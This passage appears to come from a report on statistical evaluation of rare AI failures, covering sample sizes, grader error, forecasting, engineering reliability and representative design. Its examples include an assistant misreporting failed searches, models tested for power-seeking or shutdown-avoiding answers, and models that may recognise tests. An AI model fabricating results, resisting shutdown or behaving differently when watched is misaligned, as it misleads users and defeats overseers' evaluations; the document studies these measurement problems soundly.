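because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A sampler who wants to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 turns without a failure. Read the other way, n turns without a failure give an upper limit of 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983. The "95%" means that if the true rate were above the limit, at least 95% of such samples would have contained a failure.

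The limit of 3 per 100,000 used above could thus come from a sample of 100,000 turns with no failures. Sorting the turns into disturbed and clean would not have improved the result, because sorting helps only when there are failures to explain. If the sampler had removed the 20,000 disturbed turns, the remaining 80,000 clean ones would have given a limit of 3/80,000, which is again 3.75 per 100,000.

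A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and three failures raise it to about 7.8/n. Testers who expect occasional failures should plan for a larger sample from the start. If they plan for 30,000 turns, find one failure and then continue to 47,000, the assistant gets a second chance to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95%.

Very rare failures mostly escape even large samples. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a chance of

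1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

of appearing at least once in a sample of a million. The sampler will probably report no failures. If users then have a billion conversations with the assistant, about a hundred of them will meet the failure.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the sample sizes needed to support several conclusions when a test finds no failures. The figures assume independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. The first row uses a one-sided error rate of 5%. The other rows compare the hypothesis that the model fails at the rate at the top of the column with the hypothesis that it fails half as often.

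| Conclusion from a test with no failures | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model with this failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall to a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

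A clean test multiplies the odds of the higher rate by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean run on AdvBench multiplies the odds by 0.77, which would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 43%. The row a regulator should use depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay needs the last row.

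The same source takes 100,000 trials as the feasible maximum, which makes every figure in the right-hand column infeasible. Production traffic may raise this limit, because users supply the contexts for free and the evaluator pays only for grading. For failures too rare for any feasible sample, the source advises against building ever larger benchmarks and says that other kinds of evidence are needed.

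Comparing two models requires much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails in 1% of cases and another in 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model, compared with 299 for the simple upper limit. For failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the evaluator needs roughly 370,000 prompts for each model.

### Repeated users, imperfect graders and new mixes of use

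These calculations treat turns as independent, and turns by the same user usually are not. An employee whose office network blocks the search tool may receive one invented answer after another, while a colleague at home receives none. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of sampled turns per user and ρ is the correlation between turns by the same user. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the number of independent turns that would carry about as much information.

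Suppose the 100,000 clean turns came from 4,000 users with 25 turns each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the sample is worth about 29,400 independent turns, and the upper limit on r rises from 3 to 10.2 per 100,000. With π at 0.2, the limit on q rises to about 12.8, and the sample no longer establishes the ceiling of 10. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the same correction to prompts written from shared templates, but describes putting the reduced sample size into the binomial formula as only a rough approximation. A beta-binomial model, which here would give each user a separate failure rate, is more accurate. Taking one turn from each user avoids the problem, but it estimates the rate for the average user instead of the average turn, and heavy users may well differ from light ones.

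Published results often leave the unit unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the total number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not per response, even though users receive individual responses.

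Graders can miss real failures and flag sound turns. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound turns it doesn't flag. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 turns are real failures, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.99%. It flags 8 of the 10 failures and about 10 of the 99,990 sound turns, so the evaluator reports about 18 failures per 100,000 turns, nearly twice the true rate. With this grader, even a flawless assistant would appear to fail about 10 times per 100,000 turns.

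If s is the sensitivity and f is the share of sound turns that the grader wrongly flags, an evaluator can recover the true rate from

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Here that is 8 per 100,000 divided by 0.7999, or 10 per 100,000. But the answer depends heavily on f. If f were 2 in 10,000, the grader would flag 28 turns per 100,000, and an evaluator who still believed f was 1 in 10,000 would calculate a rate of 22.5 per 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that f is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 turns known to be sound, with none flagged by the grader. Having people reread every flagged turn is usually less work, since there are only 18 in 100,000. That removes the false alarms and leaves 8 real failures, but it does not find the 2 that the grader missed.

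A random sample can also help predict the failure rate for a different mix of uses. Suppose a sample contains 90,000 turns of everyday questions with 9 failures and 10,000 turns of web research with 10 failures. The failure rates are 10 and 100 per 100,000 turns, and the overall rate is 19 per 100,000. A firm whose employees use the assistant equally for both can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 failures per 100,000 turns. This assumes that the firm's web research resembles the web research in the sample. The estimate is also imprecise, because the web research rate is based on ten failures and could plausibly be anywhere between 48 and 184 per 100,000. Even if the everyday rate is exact, the firm's rate could be as low as 29 or as high as 97 per 100,000.

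Reweighting can't correct for uses that are missing from the sample. Suppose a tenth of the firm's turns involve attached files, which Williams and colleagues leave out of their sample. The firm's overall rate could then be anything from about 50 per 100,000, if the assistant never misreports attached files, to more than 10,000 per 100,000, if it always does. Having only a few such turns in the sample would help little, because three turns without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%.

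The problem is worse for benchmarks, since their prompts don't come from real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A clean result on such a benchmark puts no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use unless someone can justify an assumption linking the two. The comparison covers only ordinary users, and adversarial prompts may well be close to what real attackers write.

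### Looking where failures are more likely

In most of the conversations in a random sample, nothing goes wrong. In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator divides the traffic into groups, samples each group at a chosen rate and then weights the results by the groups' true shares. Model A from the earlier example misreports 2% of failed searches and is otherwise truthful. If searches fail in 5% of conversations, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 500 failed searches and 10 misreports. This gives an overall misreporting rate of 0.1%, with a standard error of about a third of that rate. If the evaluator instead samples 5,000 conversations with a failed search and 5,000 without, there will be about 100 misreports, and the standard error will fall to about a tenth of the rate.

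In stratified sampling, as in shielding, the evaluator uses a known interfering condition, here to decide where to look. But stratified sampling does not depend on a complete list of such conditions. If the evaluator chooses the groups badly, the weighted estimate is less precise but still correct.

*Importance sampling* generalises the idea. If context x makes up a share P(x) of real use and the evaluator draws it with probability Q(x), each failure in that context counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures. An evaluator might draw suspicious-looking conversations at fifty times their natural rate and count each failure among them as one fiftieth. The method becomes unreliable if failures also occur in contexts the evaluator rarely samples. If the evaluator draws innocent-looking conversations at a hundredth of their natural rate, one failure among them counts as a hundred, and the whole estimate may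 depend on whether the sample happens to include it. Red-teamers also concentrate on unusual contexts, but they rarely know P(x) or Q(x), so they can rarely convert the number of failures they find into a rate for ordinary use.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. Their method relies on the randomness of a model's responses. Asking the same question many times gives an estimate of its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A question that produced only refusals when first tested may turn out to have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000.

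As the number of questions grows, so does the highest elicitation probability among them, and Jones and colleagues found that it grows in a fairly regular way. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and take the ten highest scores in the test. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) implies that the highest scores approximately follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is large. The researchers fit that line and extend it to find the score that only one question in a million, say, would exceed.

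To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the highest elicitation probability is about 0.012% among 100 questions (−log p = 9) and about 0.25% among 1,000 (−log p = 6). If the straight-line trend holds, every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two thirds. Among 10,000 questions −log p would be 4, a probability of 1.8%, and among 100,000 it would be 2.7, or about 7%. A tester who had asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would most likely have seen nothing wrong.

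To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low matter most because they make a model look safer than it is. In a more ordinary setting, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. They caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

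They also calculate the chance that at least one of n questions produces the behaviour when the model answers each once,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

and find that it can be high even when every single elicitation probability is low. Someone who sorts failures into disturbed and undisturbed conversations should bear this in mind, because some failures will have no cause in the context beyond bad luck. A context with a high elicitation probability, on the other hand, is a good place to look for an interfering condition that nobody has listed yet.

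Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions and the later ones come from the same distribution, and they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Because the line depends on only ten questions, an unlucky test set can make the forecast badly wrong. (Deployment simulation, which replays the openings of real conversations with an unreleased model, has forecast errors too.) Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a remedy, since testers often know what a harmful response looks like and could estimate its probability more directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another method, which steers the search through the model's internal activations because standard rare-event methods are hard to apply to discrete text. The resulting estimates could be used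 in the forecasts.

### Limits from aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into the same limits long before chatbots. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software does not wear out. In their model, a program fails unpredictably because it receives unpredictable inputs from its surroundings, and some of them expose a design flaw. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Engineers call this distribution of inputs the operational profile, and it corresponds to an assistant's context distribution. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, conclude that predicting reliability from tests requires test cases that are statistically representative of use. They remark that an operating system's reliability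 differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

In aviation, the tolerable failure rates are too low to confirm by testing in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing faster than real time helps only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. For a system with one input a day and tests that last a tenth of a second, the wait would be 1.3 years, but a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs every second. An AI assistant is much easier to test, since a developer can run thousands of conversations at once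 and the tolerable failure rates are usually far higher. But testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which Butler and Finelli say often takes much longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone should believe after a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior beliefs about the failure rate, they derive the probability that the program will run for a further time t without failing:

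t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program thus has an even chance of running as long again. By the same reasoning, an assistant that has completed 100,000 clean turns has an even chance of another 100,000, but only about a 9% chance of another million. Anyone who wants more confidence than this needs other grounds for it. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants an even chance that the program will run for a million, must essentially have believed before testing that it would run that long.

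A developer might base such a belief on a record of safe releases. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, someone who started with no knowledge of the success rate should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh would be safe with probability 11/12. Even this is probably too high, because it assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones.

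Repairs cause another difficulty, because correcting one fault may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused. Further debugging also brings diminishing returns, since the faults that cause failures most often are removed first. In their data from a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Developers usually correct an AI model by training it further, which can change its behaviour in unrelated contexts, so evidence from before the correction only partly applies to the corrected model.

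Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, insist that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit, although others often credit them with one. What anyone can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. By then, faster computers had made very large simulated tests possible, but doubts had shifted to the simulation itself and to the "test oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. For an assistant, the grader is the oracle, and a grader error rate of 1 in 10,000 is enough to spoil a measurement.

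The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which applies the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate, to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years. Showing that they match the human rate of reported injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury, because injuries are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety before release by test-driving alone.

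Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven about that far without anyone at the wheel. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and, by its own figures, had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Those miles included at least one fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on Tucson.com, describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car struck the rider.

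This death has to be counted even though the Waymo car arguably did nothing wrong, because the human figure of 1.09 includes every death, whoever was at fault. Leaving it out after the event would be the same mistake as excusing an assistant's failures after reading them. If it is the only death, the upper limit is 4.7/n, so the cars would need about 435 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the human rate.

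The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in the same places. Companies must report even trivial contacts that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police, so the institute first had to decide which crashes to count. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles would normally have reached the police. Counting only crashes of that kind, they found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Someone deciding whether to allow the cars in another city would need to know which of these cities it resembles.

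Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that the cars and the driving stay the same while the miles accumulate. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini calls this "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used" and says he thinks their conclusion is right on that assumption. Waymo's record does not quite satisfy it. In May 2026, for instance, the company stopped driving on freeways in Phoenix and other cities while it worked on how its cars handle construction sites. AI assistants satisfy it even less well. OpenAI had two models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in use within the four months that Williams and colleagues sampled, and a clean record for GPT-5.2 would have been only a reason for optimism about GPT-5.4.

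## What psychology learned from sampling situations instead of controlling them

From the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik accused his colleagues of a double standard. They took some care over which people they tested, because they wanted to generalise beyond them, but they chose situations for convenience and generalised about those too. An evaluator does much the same by writing thirty prompts and using the results to report how an assistant behaves in general.

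### Sampling situations as one samples people

*The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) contrasts Brunswik's proposal with systematic design, in which an experimenter varies one or a few factors and holds the others constant or lets them vary at random. Shielding an AI model from known disturbances is a systematic design. Brunswik objected that such designs link features that vary independently in ordinary life and separate features that usually occur together.

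His example of tying is the Galton bar experiment, in which people estimate the sizes of objects at a fixed distance. Because the distance never changes, a bigger object casts a bigger image on the retina, and nobody can tell whether people are judging the size of the object or of its image. Outside the laboratory, distances vary, so a nearby cup can cast a bigger image than a distant house.

Factorial designs combine every value of one factor with every value of another equally often, so the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose a tester crosses working and failed searches with common and obscure requests, and runs each of the four combinations 250 times. This isolates the effect of a failed search well. But if searches for obscure requests fail more often in real use, the test has removed that connection, and its overall failure rate describes a mix of conversations that no user population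 produces. Brunswik compared an experiment of this kind to "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". Some combinations may not occur in real use at all.

Under *representative design*, the experimenter draws situations at random from the environment that the conclusions are meant to cover. Their features keep their natural frequencies and correlations, and the researcher tries to separate the effects later, in the statistical analysis. In 1944 Brunswik had an experimenter follow a psychology student through her day at intervals over four weeks. At random moments the experimenter asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, then measured it, which gave 180 situations. According to Hoffrage and Hertwig, these included streets, the campus and the laboratory, and Brunswik admitted that the sample might not represent "life" perfectly but thought it far more varied than anything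 a laboratory could offer.

Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, argues that the sizes people *attend to* have a distribution with a definite central tendency. This answers the objection that there is no population of sizes to sample from, since anyone can measure any object, part of an object or gap between objects. Similarly, the contexts that users bring to an AI assistant form a population, and production traffic is a sample of it, even though nobody can sample from all possible contexts.

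Brunswik also wrote that a representative sample includes the occasional major failure while fully recognising the favourable cases, so that ordinary sampling statistics apply to the whole environment (quoted in Brunswik Society, 2022).

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he used the term *ecological validity* to describe how a sensory cue relates to the object in the world that it indicates. The term now usually refers more broadly to how well a laboratory result carries over to real life. In his sense, the size of the retinal image has some ecological validity as a cue to the size of the object, and a correlation can measure how much. Wording typical of benchmarks would have high ecological validity as a sign that a conversation is a test if such wording rarely appeared elsewhere.

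Brunswik called representative design "a formidable task in practice" and expected hybrids of the two designs to become more common. He conceded that his 1944 study had no precisely defined population of situations. Production logs make representative design much easier, because users have already supplied the situations, but researchers still have to define the population they are sampling. Williams and colleagues faced this problem too, since their sample left out business customers and attached files.

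### Overconfidence and the choice of questions

Research on overconfidence gives the clearest evidence that the choice of situations can change a conclusion. Psychologists asked people questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Atlanta or Baltimore?" and how confident they were in their answers, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. People's average confidence was usually higher than the share of questions they got right, and many researchers attributed this to a flaw in human reasoning.

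Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suspected that people looked overconfident because of how researchers chose the questions. Asked whether Atlanta or Baltimore is larger, someone might choose Atlanta because it has one of the world's busiest airports and cities with such airports tend to be larger. Dhami and colleagues report that this rule picks the right city in 60% of pairs from the 50 largest American cities. A person who has learned this and says they are 60% confident is well calibrated on randomly chosen pairs. But Baltimore was the larger city, and a researcher who prefers surprising pairs like this one will make the same person look overconfident.

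In a 1991 experiment, people answered 71.7% of questions about randomly drawn German cities correctly, with a mean confidence of 70.8%. On a selected set of general-knowledge questions, they answered 52.9% correctly, with a mean confidence of 66.7%. Critics pointed out that the random questions were much easier. Researchers already knew that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so difficulty alone might explain the difference in overconfidence.

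*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) collected 130 sets of results. It counted questions as representative only if the original researchers had defined an environment, such as all the countries in the world, and sampled from it at random.

| | Selected questions | Representative questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sets of results | 95 | 35 |
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
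| Correct answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence, with 95% interval | 9 points (7 to 11) | 1 point (−1 to 3) |
| Overconfidence in hard sets matched for difficulty | 10 points (8 to 12) | 5 points (3 to 7) |

People were equally confident on both kinds of question but differed in accuracy. The 8-point gap in overconfidence is large, at slightly more than one standard deviation of the results within each group. In the matched comparison, where people answered 65% correctly in both groups, the gap shrinks to 5 points, so difficulty explains only part of the original gap. People were still somewhat overconfident on the representative questions in that comparison.

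Even the remaining 5 points may not show a flaw in reasoning. If a set contains many misleading questions by chance, accuracy falls but confidence doesn't, so sets picked out for being hard will show some overconfidence simply because of how they were picked. When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own representative data for this effect and for errors in how people use the confidence scale, the relation between difficulty and overconfidence fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant. They advise caution in drawing conclusions about causes, since the 130 sets came from studies that differed in many other ways.

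As with red-teaming, the failure rate on questions chosen because they mislead is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary ones. The comparison is weaker evidence against shielding, because the researchers mostly selected their questions rather than holding conditions constant.

Direct comparisons with controlled designs gave mixed results. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that recorded how people weigh information in both realistic and artificial cases. Six showed some difference and three showed none. In one of the studies, seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of 64 invented pigs and appeared to use between nine and eleven features of each pig. When they rated eight real pigs from photographs, they appeared to use fewer than three. But eight pigs are too few for a regression to detect many influences, so the contrast probably exaggerates the effect of the design. In another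 study, business students weighed two features of cars differently when the features varied independently than when they varied realistically, yet the statistical models of the two conditions predicted the students' ratings of further cars equally well. A controlled test may therefore mislead us about why a system responds as it does and still predict its responses adequately.

### A handful of stimuli is a small sample

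Herbert Clark made a statistical version of Brunswik's complaint in 1973, apparently independently. He criticised experiments that compared how long people took to judge sentences such as "A daisy is a flower" and "A daisy is a plant". If researchers used only triplets like daisy, flower and plant, in which one category word is more common than the other, they could find a highly reliable difference that would be small and much less reliable across the language as a whole. Their mistake, which Clark called the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, was to treat their chosen words as if they were all the words there are (a fixed effect) rather than as a sample (a random effect). Dhami and colleagues note that later statisticians considered his proposed corrections inadequate, though the fallacy is easy to demonstrate.

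Suppose an evaluator writes five conversations in which a search fails, and runs an assistant 1,000 times on each. It misreports the search in 0%, 0%, 0%, 1% and 9% of runs, an average of 2%. Treating the 5,000 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 2.4%. This is a fair statement about these five conversations. If the claim is about failed searches in general, the relevant variance is

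τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

where k is the number of conversations, n the number of runs of each, τ² the variance in failure rates between conversations and σ² the average variance between runs of the same conversation. More runs shrink only the second term. With k = 5 the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points and the interval stretches from zero to roughly 7%, and even that is optimistic, because the formula works poorly for so few and such uneven conversations. Fifty conversations with 100 runs each would cost the same 5,000 runs and, if the rates varied to a similar extent, reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points. (The clustering correction for repeated users follows the same logic.) None of this helps if the evaluator wrote all fifty conversations in the same style.

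In *The Generalizability Crisis*, Tal Yarkoni (2022) extends Clark's argument from words to tasks, experimenters, laboratories and anything else that a researcher fixes but wants to generalise over. One of his examples is a replication, run in many laboratories, of the finding that describing a robber's face makes witnesses worse at recognising him. All the laboratories showed the same video. Testing more witnesses made the estimate for that video more precise, but it could not show whether another robber's face would have given the same result.

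### Randomising what seems incidental

Beatrice Baribault and colleagues (2018), in *Metastudies for Robust Tests of Theory*, used a method between fixing incidental features and sampling whole situations from life. They repeated a study of whether a cue that people do not consciously notice can change how quickly and accurately they respond. They varied sixteen features, such as display times and colours, at random across nearly 5,000 very small experiments, with 346 participants at six sites. They then used a hierarchical statistical model to pool the results and estimate how much the effect depended on each feature. They found little sign of the original effect anywhere in this range. If they had used a single setting, a defender of the effect could have blamed that setting for the result.

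An evaluator could do the same with the flooring conversation by randomly varying the product, the user's tone, the language, the length of the earlier conversation, the wording of the error and the date, while making half the searches fail. If misreporting rises with failed searches across these variations, it is hard to attribute the rise to one odd prompt. The method still covers only the features the evaluator thought to vary. The evaluator also usually chooses the proportions for convenience, so the results show how robust the effect is but not how often users will encounter misreporting.

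Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, proposed another compromise, which keeps the real proportions. Researchers first measure how often each feature occurs in the environment and how the features correlate, and then build artificial cases with the same frequencies and correlations. For AI models this would mean synthetic conversations in which searches fail as often as they do in the logs, and on the same kinds of request. Even researchers who professed to follow Brunswik rarely did this. Dhami and colleagues examined 42 of their studies with invented cases and found that only three preserved the natural combinations of features. Thirty-three crossed all the features with one another, and none of those screened out unrealistic cases.

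### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers often cannot sample the situations they care about, because those situations lie in the future or because studying them directly would be unethical. They then study a substitute, such as rats in place of people, and need a reason to think the result also holds for the target. In *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the difficulty of finding such a reason the *extrapolator's circle*. Researchers seem to need to know how cause and effect work in the target before they can tell whether the substitute resembles it in the respects that matter, but if they knew that, they would not need the substitute.

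Trott reviews Steel's answer, *comparative process tracing*, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Researchers work out the stages by which the cause produces its effect in the substitute, identify the stages where the target is most likely to differ, and compare the two only at those stages. Steel recommends this instead of assuming that results carry over unless someone knows of a relevant difference. That assumption is a poor rule because it makes extrapolation easiest where researchers know least.

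His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. Researchers cannot ethically feed it to people in a trial, and although exposed populations have more cancer, other causes might explain that. Researchers therefore compared how rats, mice and humans metabolize it. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the substance very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same kind of mutation as rats. The researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, although they had not observed the whole process in any person.

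This breaks the circle only if the researchers already have good reason to think that an important difference would show up at the stages they compare. Biologists knew that metabolism often determines whether a substance causes cancer, but AI evaluators still lack a comparable theory. An evaluator who wants to carry a result from a shielded test to ordinary use could still compare some stages, such as whether the assistant receives the error in the same form and whether it acknowledges the failure in its written reasoning. If the assistant's reasoning mentions a test in the laboratory but not in real conversations, the evaluator has found a relevant difference, like the one in the mouse's liver. Similar reasoning in both settings is weaker evidence, because a relevant difference may not appear in the text.

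AI evaluators have an advantage over toxicologists because they can usually check ordinary failures against a small sample of real conversations. The circularity therefore matters mainly for unreleased models, new uses, and harms too serious to wait for.

Steel adds that an intervention can change the system it is meant to improve. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village allowed two rice harvests a year and at first raised incomes. Landowners then found that harvesting machines suited the new schedule better than hired workers, and the poorer villagers lost wages. An AI developer faces a similar risk if people trust a more honest assistant with tasks they would not have given the old one. Even a careful sample of the old assistant's conversations would contain few examples of those tasks.

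### Running the same context again

Researchers on language models have drawn on parts of this tradition, though more often to give advice than to carry out studies. Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, use "ecological validity" in its later sense. They ask evaluators to match the context of real use, choose test items that cover what people would encounter there, and measure what matters to those people. They accept that realism takes time and money, and recommend cheaper substitutes as long as evaluators state what the substitutes leave out.

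Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a model cannot replace observing it across varied contexts. They cite a classifier meant to detect from a model's activations whether the model represented a statement as true. It was trained on affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones. This is Clark's fallacy again, because the researchers had fixed the sentence form. Friedman and Duede add that a person who believes something usually holds to it across contexts, whereas one who merely accepts it for practical purposes may drop it when the stakes change. To tell which description better fits a model, researchers have to vary the stakes and observe its behavior.

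Researchers can give a language model exactly the same context a hundred times, and it will have no memory of the earlier runs. Brunswik could not do this with his student, because once she had estimated the size of a cup, she would remember her answer the next time.

Suppose an evaluator samples many real conversations with failed searches, runs the assistant once on each, and finds that it misreports the search in 2% of them. The assistant may have a 2% chance of misreporting in every context, or it may always misreport in one context out of fifty and never in the rest. Running each context once can't distinguish these cases, but running each a hundred times can. In the first case, most contexts will produce a few misreports. In the second, nearly all will produce none, while a few will produce a hundred. The difference matters to users because asking again usually helps in the first case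 and never does in the second.

However, the variance formula implies that an evaluator can estimate the overall rate most precisely by running as many contexts as the budget allows, once each. The evaluator might therefore run a large sample once, then rerun the contexts where the model failed and a random selection of the rest. Everything the model receives must stay the same in each rerun, including search results and error messages, so a live search tool would be unsuitable because its output can change.

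The evaluator can also change one thing in a real context and run it again, for example by replacing the error with a normal search result. Or they can give the unchanged context to two different models. Brunswik had to use statistics afterwards to separate the effects of correlated features. An evaluator of a language model can take a conversation from real use, with its features in their natural combination, and then experiment on it. But it can be hard to change only one feature. A page of search results is longer than an error message and also includes the price of the flooring, so the assistant no longer has a reason to invent one.

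## Controlled experiments that vary or remove known conditions

An evaluator can find out whether a search error affected the model's behavior in a conversation by replacing the error with a normal result and rerunning the conversation. A controlled experiment does this for several suspected conditions at once, across many conversations. It can also show whether two conditions have a larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest.

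### Building the experiment

The evaluator first decides which system the result will describe. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is just as fragile in the box, but a test of the boxed glass measures the glass and the box together. For the claim about tools, the system is the assistant with its scaffold, so the evaluator keeps the scaffold the same unless it is one of the conditions under test.

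The next step is to list the suspected conditions, such as a failed search, an impatient user or an instruction to sound confident. Each needs a definition that doesn't depend on how the assistant performs. If an evaluator calls a request "confusing" because the assistant got it wrong, every failure can be blamed on confusion. "The product name has two meanings" is a better definition because anyone can check it beforehand. Voudouris and colleagues suggest taking first guesses about which conditions matter from personality psychology and behavioural economics, which have theories of how incentives and social context affect behaviour.

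The evaluator then builds versions of a task that are identical except for one condition, such as the flooring conversation with a search error and the same conversation with a page of prices. The evaluator runs the versions in random order so that a change in the service partway through doesn't affect only one of them.

Some versions should also be run twice unchanged, to measure noise. Suppose the same version produces 8 misreports in 200 runs and 14 in the next 200. The rate rose from 4% to 7% although nothing changed, so a 3-point difference between two different versions, at 200 runs each, is no reason to think the change between them matters.

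To study two conditions at once, the evaluator uses a factorial design, which tests every combination of them. The misreporting rates in this example are invented.

| | No instruction to sound confident | Instruction to sound confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search works | 1% | 2% |
| Search fails | 5% | 10% |

The main effect of a condition is its average effect across the values of the other condition. A failed search adds 4 points without the instruction and 8 points with it, so its main effect is 6 points. The instruction adds 1 point without a failed search and 5 points with one, so its main effect is 3 points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of a failed search, 8 − 4 = 4 points.

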